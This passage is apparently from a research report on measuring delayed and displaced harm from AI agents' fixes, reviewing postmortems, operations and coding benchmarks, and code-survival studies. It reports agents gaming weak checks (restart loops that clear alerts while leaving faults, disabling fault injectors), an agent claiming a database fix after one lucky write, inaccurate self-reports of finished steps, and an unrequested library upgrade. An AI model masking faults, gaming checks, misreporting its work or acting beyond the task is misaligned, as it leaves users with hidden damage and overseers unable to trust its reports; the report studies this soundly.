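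Slow harm is particularly likely to go unreported. On February 17, 2025, a code issue stopped some login records from reaching Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft security tool that customers use to spot suspicious activity. The missing records affected alerts and the detection of unusual behaviour. Microsoft deployed a fix on November 30, more than nine months later. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026), the company disclosed this in a notice in its message centre for customers. The data remained available elsewhere, so a careful investigator could still have found it. But the issue locked nobody out, and a missed alert looks the same as having nothing to report. There is no indication that the code issue came from a fix or from an agent, but an agent's fix with the same effect could easily stay out of the public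 record for just as long.

Delay also makes it harder to trace harm that people do notice. Microsoft lists the search for the defect as one of three reasons recovery took so long. An organisation with fewer specialists might have restored service by adding servers and never found the July update. Its postmortem would then have blamed the traffic, and readers would have wrongly treated the incident as evidence about traffic surges.

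Even good investigators have to decide what to call the cause. The final report treats the defect as the cause of the November outage and the other conditions as triggers. This is reasonable, because failovers and busy hours are routine and the defect should not have been there. But without the Teams failover, the outage might not have happened that day, and without the redirected traffic, it might have stayed in a few regions. Someone counting the harmful fixes behind this outage would get one or three, depending on whether they include the failover and the redirected traffic.

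Postmortem accounts can also change quickly. The preliminary report of November 15 attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before. Five days later, the final report attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. The two explanations may refer to the same event, but they suggest different precautions. Microsoft could schedule maintenance outside peak hours or pause it after a failover, whereas an unexpected fault would call for more spare capacity.

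Organisations also write postmortems about themselves, and have reasons to present an incident favourably. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits if readers blame the permissions rather than the tool. A newspaper benefits from a story about a rogue AI. Either account could still be accurate, but outsiders rarely have the logs to check.

A company that runs operations agents could produce much better evidence from its own records by taking a random sample of the incidents its agents marked as resolved, including those that caused no complaints. It could check each one after a month for a return of the fault, later changes that undid the fix, and new problems in connected services. A random sample of 500 of Microsoft's 35,000 incidents would probably contain about five harmful fixes if the true rate were 1%, and probably none if it were 0.01%.

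## How do tests of operations agents decide that a fix worked?

Benchmarks record every attempt an agent makes, including uneventful successes, so they avoid the main weakness of postmortems. Their designers also plant the faults, so they know what a real fix has to change. But most runs last 30 to 90 minutes, and the results depend heavily on the success check, the procedure used to decide whether a fix worked.

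SREGym, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, is typical. Each run starts with a working application, such as a small social network, that receives requests from simulated users. The application runs on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines. The benchmark then injects a fault, such as the wrong network port for the service that handles user accounts. The agent can read logs and metrics and run commands. It submits a written diagnosis, tries to repair the system, and reports when it has finished. Then the success check runs.

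A check for this fault could test whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, or whether the service is set to the right port. Silencing the alert would pass only the first test. A workaround, such as a small program that forwards traffic from one port to the other, would pass the first two but leave the wrong setting in place.

### A restart loop that passes

ITBench counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears, even if the underlying defect remains. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested an operations agent of that name on 18 of ITBench's repair problems. They found that the agent succeeded in eight of them by restarting the failing pods (running copies of a program) one after another. Clark and colleagues describe the same eight as problems that a generic restart loop can "solve" without fixing the defect. The best version of STRATUS solved nine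 of the 18. If all eight restart cases are among those nine, only one of its successes needed anything else.

This differs slightly from ordinary masking, because the restart really did remove the fault in the test. Chen and colleagues explain that the injected faults did not survive a restart because the tool that injected them no longer recognised the new pod. On a live service, a wrong setting or a failing disk would still be there, and the same restart would only hide it for a while. Watching the test system for longer would not have exposed the problem, since no fault was left to return. The benchmark needed faults that survive a restart, as many real ones do.

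A related weakness is that some other tests use tools that produce symptoms directly, for example by repeatedly dropping network packets. Clark and colleagues point out that the only real fix is then to stop the tool. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent can find the programs that inject the faults and switch them off. SREGym hides these programs and creates most of its faults by changing the system itself, so that there is a defect to repair.

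### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

SREGym has 90 problems. Clark and colleagues ran four pairings of an agent and a language model three times on each problem, both with and without unrelated disturbances such as pods that crash and recover by themselves. The agents fixed the problem in 40.4% to 78.5% of runs, depending on the pairing and whether there were disturbances. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all of which now have stronger successors.

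When the first diagnosis was wrong, agents still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, and STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate. Without disturbances, it repaired the system in 78.5% of runs and got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 54.8%, so about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

The figure alone doesn't show that these are masked faults. Agents submit the diagnosis before they start the repair and can change their minds when the failure persists. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. A diagnosis graded as wrong can also be mostly right, because a language model does the grading and the diagnosis must do well on at least seven of nine questions. Most importantly, SREGym's success check tests whether the fault remains, as well as whether programs are healthy and requests succeed.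 If the check works as intended, a fix that leaves the fault in place fails.

Some of these successes probably involve luck. Clark and colleagues also saw agents recognise a familiar symptom and apply the usual remedy without understanding the cause, though they don't report how often. With disturbances, STRATUS still repaired 44% of the runs it misdiagnosed, though it averaged hardly more attempts on them than on runs it diagnosed correctly (1.61 against 1.55). Repeated attempts are therefore a weaker explanation for those repairs. Benchmark designers could learn more by asking agents for a second diagnosis after the repair.

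SREGym's metastable failures, which are overloads that outlast their trigger, are a clearer example of an incomplete repair. Each combines a bad application setting with a hidden limit on processor time or memory. Agents sometimes restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs, but they almost never found the limit. The limit presumably stayed in place in those runs and could contribute to another overload.

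### Undoing fixes that make things worse

STRATUS has a rule meant to stop an agent from leaving a system worse than it found it. Chen and colleagues call it *transactional no-regression*. It depends on a severity score:

**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The weights are positive numbers, and a total outage has infinite severity. Before a repair, the agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade to a faulty version of a program raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

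STRATUS can undo its changes only if every command has a reverse, so it rejects commands that have none or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it. It also lets only one of its agents change the system at a time. Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that severity after each completed attempt is never higher than it was at the start.

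On 13 AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved nine when it could undo a failed repair and try again, three when it could try again but not undo, and two when it had a single attempt. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a failed repair often leaves the system in a worse state for the next attempt.

The guarantee is much narrower than its name suggests, partly because it covers only what the severity score counts. For example, the rule would keep the checkout agent's retry setting because the change cleared an alert while the payment service was still healthy. Because the score is a sum, the rule would also accept a fix that cleared two alerts in one service and caused one in another, if all three had equal weight.

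The proof also assumes that the system stays the same unless an agent changes it. A memory leak breaks this assumption. The rule would keep a restart that clears the alert, but the guarantee doesn't cover the alert's return four days later. It also doesn't cover harm during an attempted fix. When severity rises to 30 during a failed upgrade, customers get worse service until the undo finishes.

Some effects can't be undone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where a change involves an application's own data or outside systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains that a database can reverse its own writes, but one agent task may edit files, insert records, update settings and call a web service, all of which handle versions differently or not at all. If other agents are writing to the same data, undoing one agent's work must not undo theirs. The paper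 proposes attaching an identifier to each task and passing it to every system the task touches. Where a system can't restore an old version, a compensating action would have to do, such as refunding a payment, though the customer would still have been without the money for a while.

Retrying also gives bad fixes more chances to pass a weak check. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of bad repairs. STRATUS allows nine retries, so an agent that never finds a good repair makes ten attempts. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. STRATUS reduces this risk by requiring cleared alerts, successful requests and healthy components at the same time before it stops.

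### Sixty faults in an hour and a half

Most benchmarks inject one problem, score one repair and start again with a clean system. In *SRE-Marathon* (September 2026), the system keeps running, and the agent has to deal with the effects of its earlier changes. About 60 faults arrive over 60 minutes at an increasing rate, followed by 30 minutes of observation with no new faults. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. The agent gets a turn every two minutes. Nobody tells it when a fault begins, so it has to work from the alerts.

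Two of the benchmark's measures bear directly on side effects. One is how much worse the service was for users, which the benchmark calculates as

**D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt**

where e is the share of requests that fail, ℓ is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q is the number of requests per second at the application's entry point. D is therefore roughly the number of requests that went badly. The benchmark divides it by the D from a run with the same faults and no agent. If 240 requests go badly without an agent and 300 with one, the *degradation level* is 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

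The other measure is the share of actions that fall outside the *affected scope*, the services that the fault could plausibly have reached. It also counts attempts at forbidden operations, but no agent made any. The table gives both measures for six of the ten methods, with each of the two language models used.

| Method | Degradation level, Kimi K2.5 | Degradation level, GPT-5.6 Luna | Actions out of scope, Kimi K2.5 | Actions out of scope, GPT-5.6 Luna |
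|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 150.5% | 93.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Keep-agent | 92.1% | 84.5% | 1.4% | 0% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 100.8% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| ORBIT | 92.8% | 98.6% | No actions | No actions |

RAG's results differed most between the two models. On each turn, RAG retrieves logs and traces for the services named in recent alerts, asks the model for a single plan, and carries it out as written. With Kimi K2.5, RAG made the service about 50% worse for users than having no agent, while with GPT-5.6 Luna it made the service slightly better than having no agent. Codex and OpsMem also did better with GPT-5.6 Luna, but ReAct, which lets the model choose each step, did better with Kimi K2.5.

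Each figure is an average of only three runs, one on each of three applications, and each application's baseline is a single run without an agent. With so few runs, chance can affect the results. ORBIT never changed anything in the system, so its level should have been 100%, but it was 92.8% and 98.6%. OpsMem took only five actions across its three runs with Kimi K2.5 and scored 124.3%. Either those few actions did a lot of damage or the measure varies widely between runs even when an agent does very little.

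RAG's 93.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna is weak evidence of any benefit. Its 150.5% with Kimi K2.5 is the highest level in the study and more likely reflects real harm, but three runs are too few to show how much of it came from the model. Keep-agent's result is another reason for caution. Its level with Kimi K2.5 was 92.1%, even though it uses the same model prompt as RAG and took almost the same number of actions (69 against 68). The main difference is that fixed rules group most of Keep-agent's alerts, while the model groups RAG's.

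The scope measure is a poor guide to harm. Nearly all of RAG's actions with Kimi K2.5 were in scope, but 47% of them did not target the faulty service of any active fault. About a third of ReAct's actions with GPT-5.6 Luna were out of scope, yet the agent left users no worse off than usual. An agent can do a lot of damage by applying the wrong remedy to the right service. The out-of-scope share also varied with the schedule of faults. For ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on one application, it was 14%, 25% and 59% under three schedules.

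*SRE-Marathon* also reveals little about successful fixes that do harm later, because so few fixes succeeded. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair counts only if the symptom stays away until then. The degradation level therefore mostly measures the effect of failed fixes. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 did better in shorter runs with five faults that stayed until the end. It repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the long runs, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways.

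The 90-minute run will catch an agent that removes capacity the system needs half an hour later, but not a leak that takes four days to fill the memory or a defect that appears only during a weekly backup. Measuring only at the entry point also misses some harm. A customer whom the shop charges twice still gets two fast, successful responses, and missing logs or broken monitoring may not affect requests. If a fix stopped requests from reaching the entry point, q would fall, and the measured degradation could fall with it.

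### Checking again after the service recovers

The newest results, from October 2026, come from 3,000 runs by Fu and colleagues, which included models close to the current frontier. After the agent finished, the benchmark kept sending traffic for three minutes and measured errors and delays. It also restarted the affected service or repeated the fault's trigger to see whether the repair held. Finally, it checked that protected data was intact and that the agent had changed only what the task allowed.

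The service recovered in 2,129 runs, but 990 of those (47%) failed one of the other checks. The agents would have succeeded 71% of the time if only recovery counted, but they succeeded 38% of the time when all the checks were applied. (The full success rate is about 35% in a separate count in the paper.) On one task with two planted faults, all 150 runs restored the service, but 135 failed another check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 59% full successes, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 54%. With only 20 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

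Some of the 990 may have been harmless, such as those in which the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. But the gap shows how much a test can miss when it checks only whether the service is back. More reasoning did little to help. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, full successes rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest.

In a side experiment, Fu and colleagues had a hidden process reintroduce a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the problem solved. Each time, it had tested the database with a single write that happened to land just before the fault returned. The benchmark's own check rejected all 11 because it measured over a longer period.

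*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores separately whether the system worked, whether the repair would last, and whether the agent cleaned up. It tested 18 pairings of an agent and a model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on lasting repair, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. These percentages come from different sets of tasks, so the gaps between them don't show how many lasting repairs had poor cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, and some of the failures were minor, such as leaving an incident marked as open after solving it.

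One InfraBench task recreates a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity didn't match the central registry and users couldn't reach their data. Some agents corrected the mismatch but made another server unreachable, which is a clear displaced side effect. The test caught this by attempting to fetch data through the whole chain, whereas a check on the registry alone would have passed.

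Inspecting a system can also cause harm, so rules that treat inspection as safe can fail. In a database recovery task, opening the database could discard the records needed to restore it. This type of harm affected 13 of the 18 pairings in at least one attempt. An undo mechanism that tracks only deliberate changes would not record it.

These benchmarks rarely include a human baseline. Fu and colleagues cite one exception, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system did so for 17.9%. On that benchmark at least, the safety checks were not too strict for a competent person to pass.

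### Comparing everything before and after

Checks like these find only the side effects that their designers thought of. A broader approach compares the state before and after a task to find any change that the task didn't call for. Trivedi, Khot and colleagues (2024) did this in *AppWorld*, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps, such as those for email, shopping and payments. Its tests check that an agent made the right changes to the apps' data and caused no *collateral damage*, meaning changes it had no reason to make. An agent that paid the right bill but also deleted an unrelated email would fail.

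Comparing a system's full state before and after a fix is practical in a simulation, where little changes unless the agent changes it. A live service creates orders, logs and temporary files all the time, so a test has to specify which resources should stay the same. *Why Cloud Agent Evals Need Side-Effect Measurement* (2026), a sales pitch for such tests, gives an invented example in which an agent told to cut cloud costs correctly deletes an idle machine but also deletes backup logs, stops a monitoring system and alters a shared network rule. Comparing the protected resources before and after would reveal all three harmful changes. Customers might not notice any of them for weeks, so a measure based on failed requests could miss them.

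Comparing states can miss the harm that an allowed change causes later. The checkout agent's retry setting would pass this comparison too, unless the test also simulated a fault in the payment service.

The comparison can also go wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose scoring code resets the database, replays the correct solution to see what the data should look like, and never restores the data as the agent left it. The benchmark's own program is unaffected because it doesn't read the database again. But if someone else's test program scores the run afterwards, it compares the correct solution with itself, which is how an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check.

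### Asking people to judge

People can consider harms that no programmed check covers. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want from an agent when it repairs harm it has caused. They showed raters invented incidents, each with two written recovery plans, and collected 1,130 comparisons. The raters scored each plan on eight qualities, including how well it avoided new harms and whether it would prevent the problem from recurring, then chose the better plan.

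The raters tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when that meant sacrificing thoroughness or longer-term considerations. This may be sensible in an emergency, when stopping the damage comes first. But an agent trained on these preferences could learn to favour fixes such as restarts, which are fast and narrowly targeted but can mask the fault. The raters also often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, agreement was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to genuine differences in values, though some of the disagreement may arise because technical plans are hard to judge on paper.

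Li and colleagues then trained a small model on these preferences and used it to choose among ten recovery plans that an agent had drafted. Human judges compared full records of what the agents did on 50 computer tasks. From these comparisons, the researchers estimate that people prefer the agent with the trained model to the same agent without it 67% of the time. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

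In one of the tasks, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. To recover well, the agent has to delete the message, check who still has access to the file, share it in the right channel and tell the people concerned. A judge can see from the record whether the agent did all this, but neither reading the record nor comparing the files would reveal whether a colleague had already copied the data.

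## What happens to agents' code repairs after the tests pass?

Coding agents leave a better record than operations agents, because a project's history keeps every change to its code. Researchers can follow an agent's change for months after the tests pass and compare it with people's changes to the same project. The results so far conflict, partly because researchers measure harm in different ways.

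SWE-bench builds its tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark runs two groups of tests on the agent's code. *Fail-to-pass* tests check that the bug is gone, and *pass-to-pass* tests check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The pass-to-pass tests are the benchmark's only check for side effects.

Suppose an online shop has a function that looks up a discount code and returns the percentage to take off. It returns 0 for a code it doesn't recognise, so customers who mistype a code pay full price without a warning. After a complaint, an agent changes the function to raise an error instead, which the checkout page shows as "code not found".

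| Code passed to the function | Result before the repair | Result after the repair | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRING10 (valid) | 10 | 10 | Pass-to-pass |
| SPRNG10 (mistyped) | 0 | Error | Fail-to-pass |
| Blank | 0 | Error | None |

Both tests pass, and the agent has done what the bug report asked. But another team's invoicing program, in a separate repository, sends a blank code for every customer without a discount and relies on getting 0 back. When it next runs, on the first of the month, it will crash at the first such customer, so the side effect is both delayed and displaced.

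*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *false acceptance*, meaning that the tests accept a program that would behave unacceptably under some real condition. If the shop's written requirements covered blank codes, one more test would catch the problem. If they didn't, or if the test environment left out the invoicing program, even a proof that the code met its requirements wouldn't reveal it.

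### What stronger checks find in accepted repairs

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that SWE-bench could miss side effects because it ran only the test files that the developer's fix had changed. An agent could therefore break a feature that the project already had tests for and still pass. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), an average of 7.8% of the accepted patches (proposed code changes) from three systems were incorrect but passed because of this flaw. It also cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early agent built on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests.

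Tests can also cover the right feature but too few cases. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. The bug involved fitting a curve to two columns of data with missing values. The test only included rows in which both values were missing, so a patch that failed when just one was missing could still pass.

One remedy is to search automatically for inputs on which the agent's patch and the developer's patch behave differently. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* introduces PatchDiff, a tool for this. If the developer's fix to the discount function had kept returning 0 for blank codes, such a search could have found the difference without any information about the invoicing program. Not every difference is a fault, though, so somebody still has to decide which behaviour is right.

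Another remedy is to ask the project's maintainers. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, even though the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by this 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

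Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. Most importantly, a patch that a maintainer rejects never reaches users. METR's result is strong evidence that passing tests is a weak standard, but it doesn't show how much harm agents' patches do in projects where people still review them.

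*SWE-Gate* (2026) makes this kind of review repeatable by turning reviewers' requests into separate tests. Many repairs that passed the ordinary tests failed these.

### Maintaining the same code over many changes

A repair can also do harm by making later work harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having agents work on the same project for up to 20 rounds. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project, and the goal is to pass the tests for a version that its developers reached later, on average after 233 days and 71 changes. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. A poor decision in an early round stays in the code unless an agent corrects it.

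The benchmark's score can give later rounds more weight:

**EvoScore = Σᵢ γⁱaᵢ ÷ Σᵢ γⁱ**

Here aᵢ is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed after round i. It is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. Suppose one pair of agents has closed 60%, 40% and 20% of the gap after rounds 1, 2 and 3, while another has closed 20%, 40% and 60%. With γ = 1, both pairs score 40%. With γ = 2, the declining pair scores 31% and the improving pair 49%.

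Chen and colleagues also counted *regressions*, in which a change makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided them in more than half. But even a 7% chance of a regression per round would leave only about 23% of tasks without one after 20 rounds. The human developers may well have broken tests during their 71 changes too, but the benchmark compares agents only with the version the developers eventually reached. The agents also had some help, because SWE-CI shows them the tests they have to pass, as *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a similar benchmark, points out.

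The comparison with human code is more direct for tasks that the agents solved. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers' code on a measure of surface style, but code from all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index, which factors in the complexity of the program's logic. Lower maintainability could make later repairs slower and riskier, although the index doesn't measure actual failures.

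More recent models also have trouble building on their own work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's earlier code. Most of the work was building, upgrading and speeding up software, not repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of steps but completing every step in only 18.5% of its attempts.

Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Inherited mistakes probably explain part of this gap. But a task that is hard for a model at one step will often be hard at the next, and most of the checks repeat tests of earlier behaviour, so one uncorrected mistake can cause several steps to fail. Starting the agent from a correct version of the code at each step would separate these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues leave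 that experiment for future work.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade. The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for this kind of comparison. When an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no problems, the step had still failed 57% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 26%.

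### What happens when developers adopt AI tools

Benchmarks leave out most of what happens in a working project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, first released in 2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that didn't. Its method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. If output rose by 50% among adopters and 10% among the others, for example, the estimated effect would be 40 percentage points.

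The projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster at first, but that gain faded. Their code also became more complex and stayed that way. Tests run at the time of each change would miss this kind of delayed side effect. However, the added complexity reflects everything developers did after adopting Cursor, and the study doesn't show that particular repairs later failed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, is more reassuring. It examined a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's work before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose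 from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of them carried the company's AI label. Yet the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to fix what AI had written. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers were apparently just busier, and the study found no significant sign of extra repair work in particular.

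This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. Other results leave room for slower harm. At the usage level of April 2026, AI was estimated to multiply bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. The extra fixes would be a benefit if developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs, but a sign of harm if they were repairing new AI-written code. The study doesn't show which, and some of the increase may come from AI tools writing titles that are easier to recognise as fixes.

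People also reviewed the code less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew to cover about 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in its analysis of 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the rest.

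### Are reverts a good measure of delayed harm?

Reverts are easy to count, but developers revert a harmful change only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best response. When the invoicing program crashes, the quickest remedy may be to stop it from sending blank codes. That would appear as an ordinary bug fix in the invoicing team's repository, and the agent's repair to the discount function would stay in place. The Microsoft gateway update of July 2026 caused no visible trouble for more than three months, and by then engineers couldn't quickly reverse it. Developers also revert changes for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a change of plan.

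For each developer, He and colleagues measured the share of pull requests that were reverts, not the share that were later reverted. If a developer undoes a colleague's faulty change, the revert counts towards the total of the developer who undid it. This matters less for the company-wide figure, which includes both developers.

But the company-wide revert rate can hide delayed harm when output is growing. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and always reverts 2% of them three months later. If output has doubled by then, the 20 reverts are only 1% of that month's 2,000 changes, even though the code is no safer. If 4% of the original changes had needed reverting, the rate would have stayed at 2%, hiding the decline in quality. He and colleagues acknowledge this dilution. It hardly affects mistakes that people reverse within days, so the flat revert rate is much better evidence about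 quick, obvious harm than about delayed harm.

### How long agents' code lasts

Researchers have also measured *code survival*, the time until somebody changes or deletes a line. If agents' code were poor, developers would presumably rewrite it sooner. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this with 1,470 pull requests by agents and 1,332 by people in the same 215 open-source projects. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 projects and examined why people changed them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched 218 projects for later pull requests that fixed the original one, and the figures for that study come from *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up by Rahman and colleagues.

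| Study | Follow-up | Any later change: agents' code against people's | Later fixes: agents' code against people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | At least 5 months | 17% lower rate if every pull request counts equally, no significant difference if every line does | 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code were fixes, against 32.5% for people's |
| Xia and Miller | Up to a year | 11% higher rate, not statistically significant | 49% higher rate |
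| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | Not measured | 62% higher odds |

Developers don't seem to rewrite agents' code sooner than people's, but two of the three studies found that agents' code needs more fixes. If 10% of people's pull requests needed a fix within a month, 62% higher odds would mean that about 15% of agents' pull requests did.

However, these results depend on how researchers measure them. In their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues repeated the survival analysis in 88 ways. Of these, 44 covered tools that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot. Agents' code lasted longer than people's in 24 of them, showed no significant difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. The other 44 covered Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks. None of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with people's code in the same projects found a difference, but there were only 31 such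 projects, too few to detect a difference smaller than about threefold.

The results on fixes depend on how researchers sort later changes into fixes and other work. When Rahman and colleagues applied a version of Xia and Miller's method to their own data, agents' code needed fixes at 0.68 times the human rate if keyword rules did most of the sorting, and at 1.37 times the human rate if language models did it. Neither result was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's 49% therefore needs confirmation on other data, but these results don't refute it, because their own sorting rules agreed much better with human judgement than those keyword rules did. After Rahman and colleagues corrected for sorting errors, about one in four later changes was a fix, for both agents' and people's code.

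People made 87.7% of the later changes to agents' code in this sample. If agents' code needs extra maintenance, most of it falls on people, and a measure of how quickly the agent finished would not count that work. People's share may have fallen since, because the sample includes only pull requests from before August 2025 and agents now do more of the work.

How long code survives is an even more indirect measure of harm than whether it is reverted. The retry setting in the checkout example would count as long-lasting code until it overloaded the payment service. Good code may also be removed early because the project no longer needs it.

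### Are agents' repairs worse than people's?

The existing studies don't answer this directly. The audits of accepted patches don't follow repairs after release, and the studies of real projects, which do follow code over time, mix repairs with new features and other work. It is also hard to compare agents' code with people's because people choose which tasks to give to agents. Agents' code will look better than it would on the same work as people's if agents get easier tasks, and worse if they get tedious work on old, fragile code. Some of the "human" code may also have been written with AI help.

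Reports of AI-related incidents don't settle the question either. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders, 81% of whom said their organisation had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging tools, and it doesn't compare these incidents with those linked to human code. Large companies have incidents regularly, and if most developers use AI, many of those incidents will involve it.

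People also make faulty fixes. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011) examined fixes to released versions of four operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. For bugs that depend on the timing of parallel tasks, 39% of fixes were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes. Agents often lack that experience too, though they can read the files quickly. These rates aren't a baseline for today's agents, because testing has changed since 2011 and operating systems are unusually hard to repair. They also aren't comparable with the 7.8% and 12.75% from the SWE-bench audits, which count wrong patches in a benchmark rather than faulty fixes that reached users.

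This evidence doesn't show that agents' repairs do more harm over time than people's. There is fairly good evidence that code developers write with AI doesn't lead to a large increase in quick reverts, but there are some signs that agents' code needs more fixes later. There is hardly any evidence either way about harm that takes months to appear or falls on another team.

Even if agents' fixes are no worse than people's, more fixes will mean more faulty ones. Before the company's push to double output, its developers each made about 2.9 bug fixes a month. If 15% of those were faulty, each developer would make about five faulty fixes a year. At the same error rate, 2.6 times as many fixes would include about 14 faulty ones per developer per year, and fewer people would be checking each change.

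## What should the outcome of a fix be compared with?

The net effect of a fix is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so anyone judging a fix has to choose a baseline, and that choice can determine whether the fix seems to have helped or harmed. Suppose 240 purchases fail in the ten minutes before an agent's fix and 90 in the ten minutes after it. Compared with the earlier period, the fix seems to have prevented 150 failures. But if a burst of traffic was ending anyway, and only 60 purchases would have failed without the fix, then it caused 30 more failures.

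Much of the careful work on baselines comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in its path. Researchers wanted a general penalty for side effects, so that designers wouldn't have to list everything the robot should leave alone. To define one, they had to choose a baseline to compare the robot's effects with.

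### A penalty for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. At each step the agent receives

**r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)**

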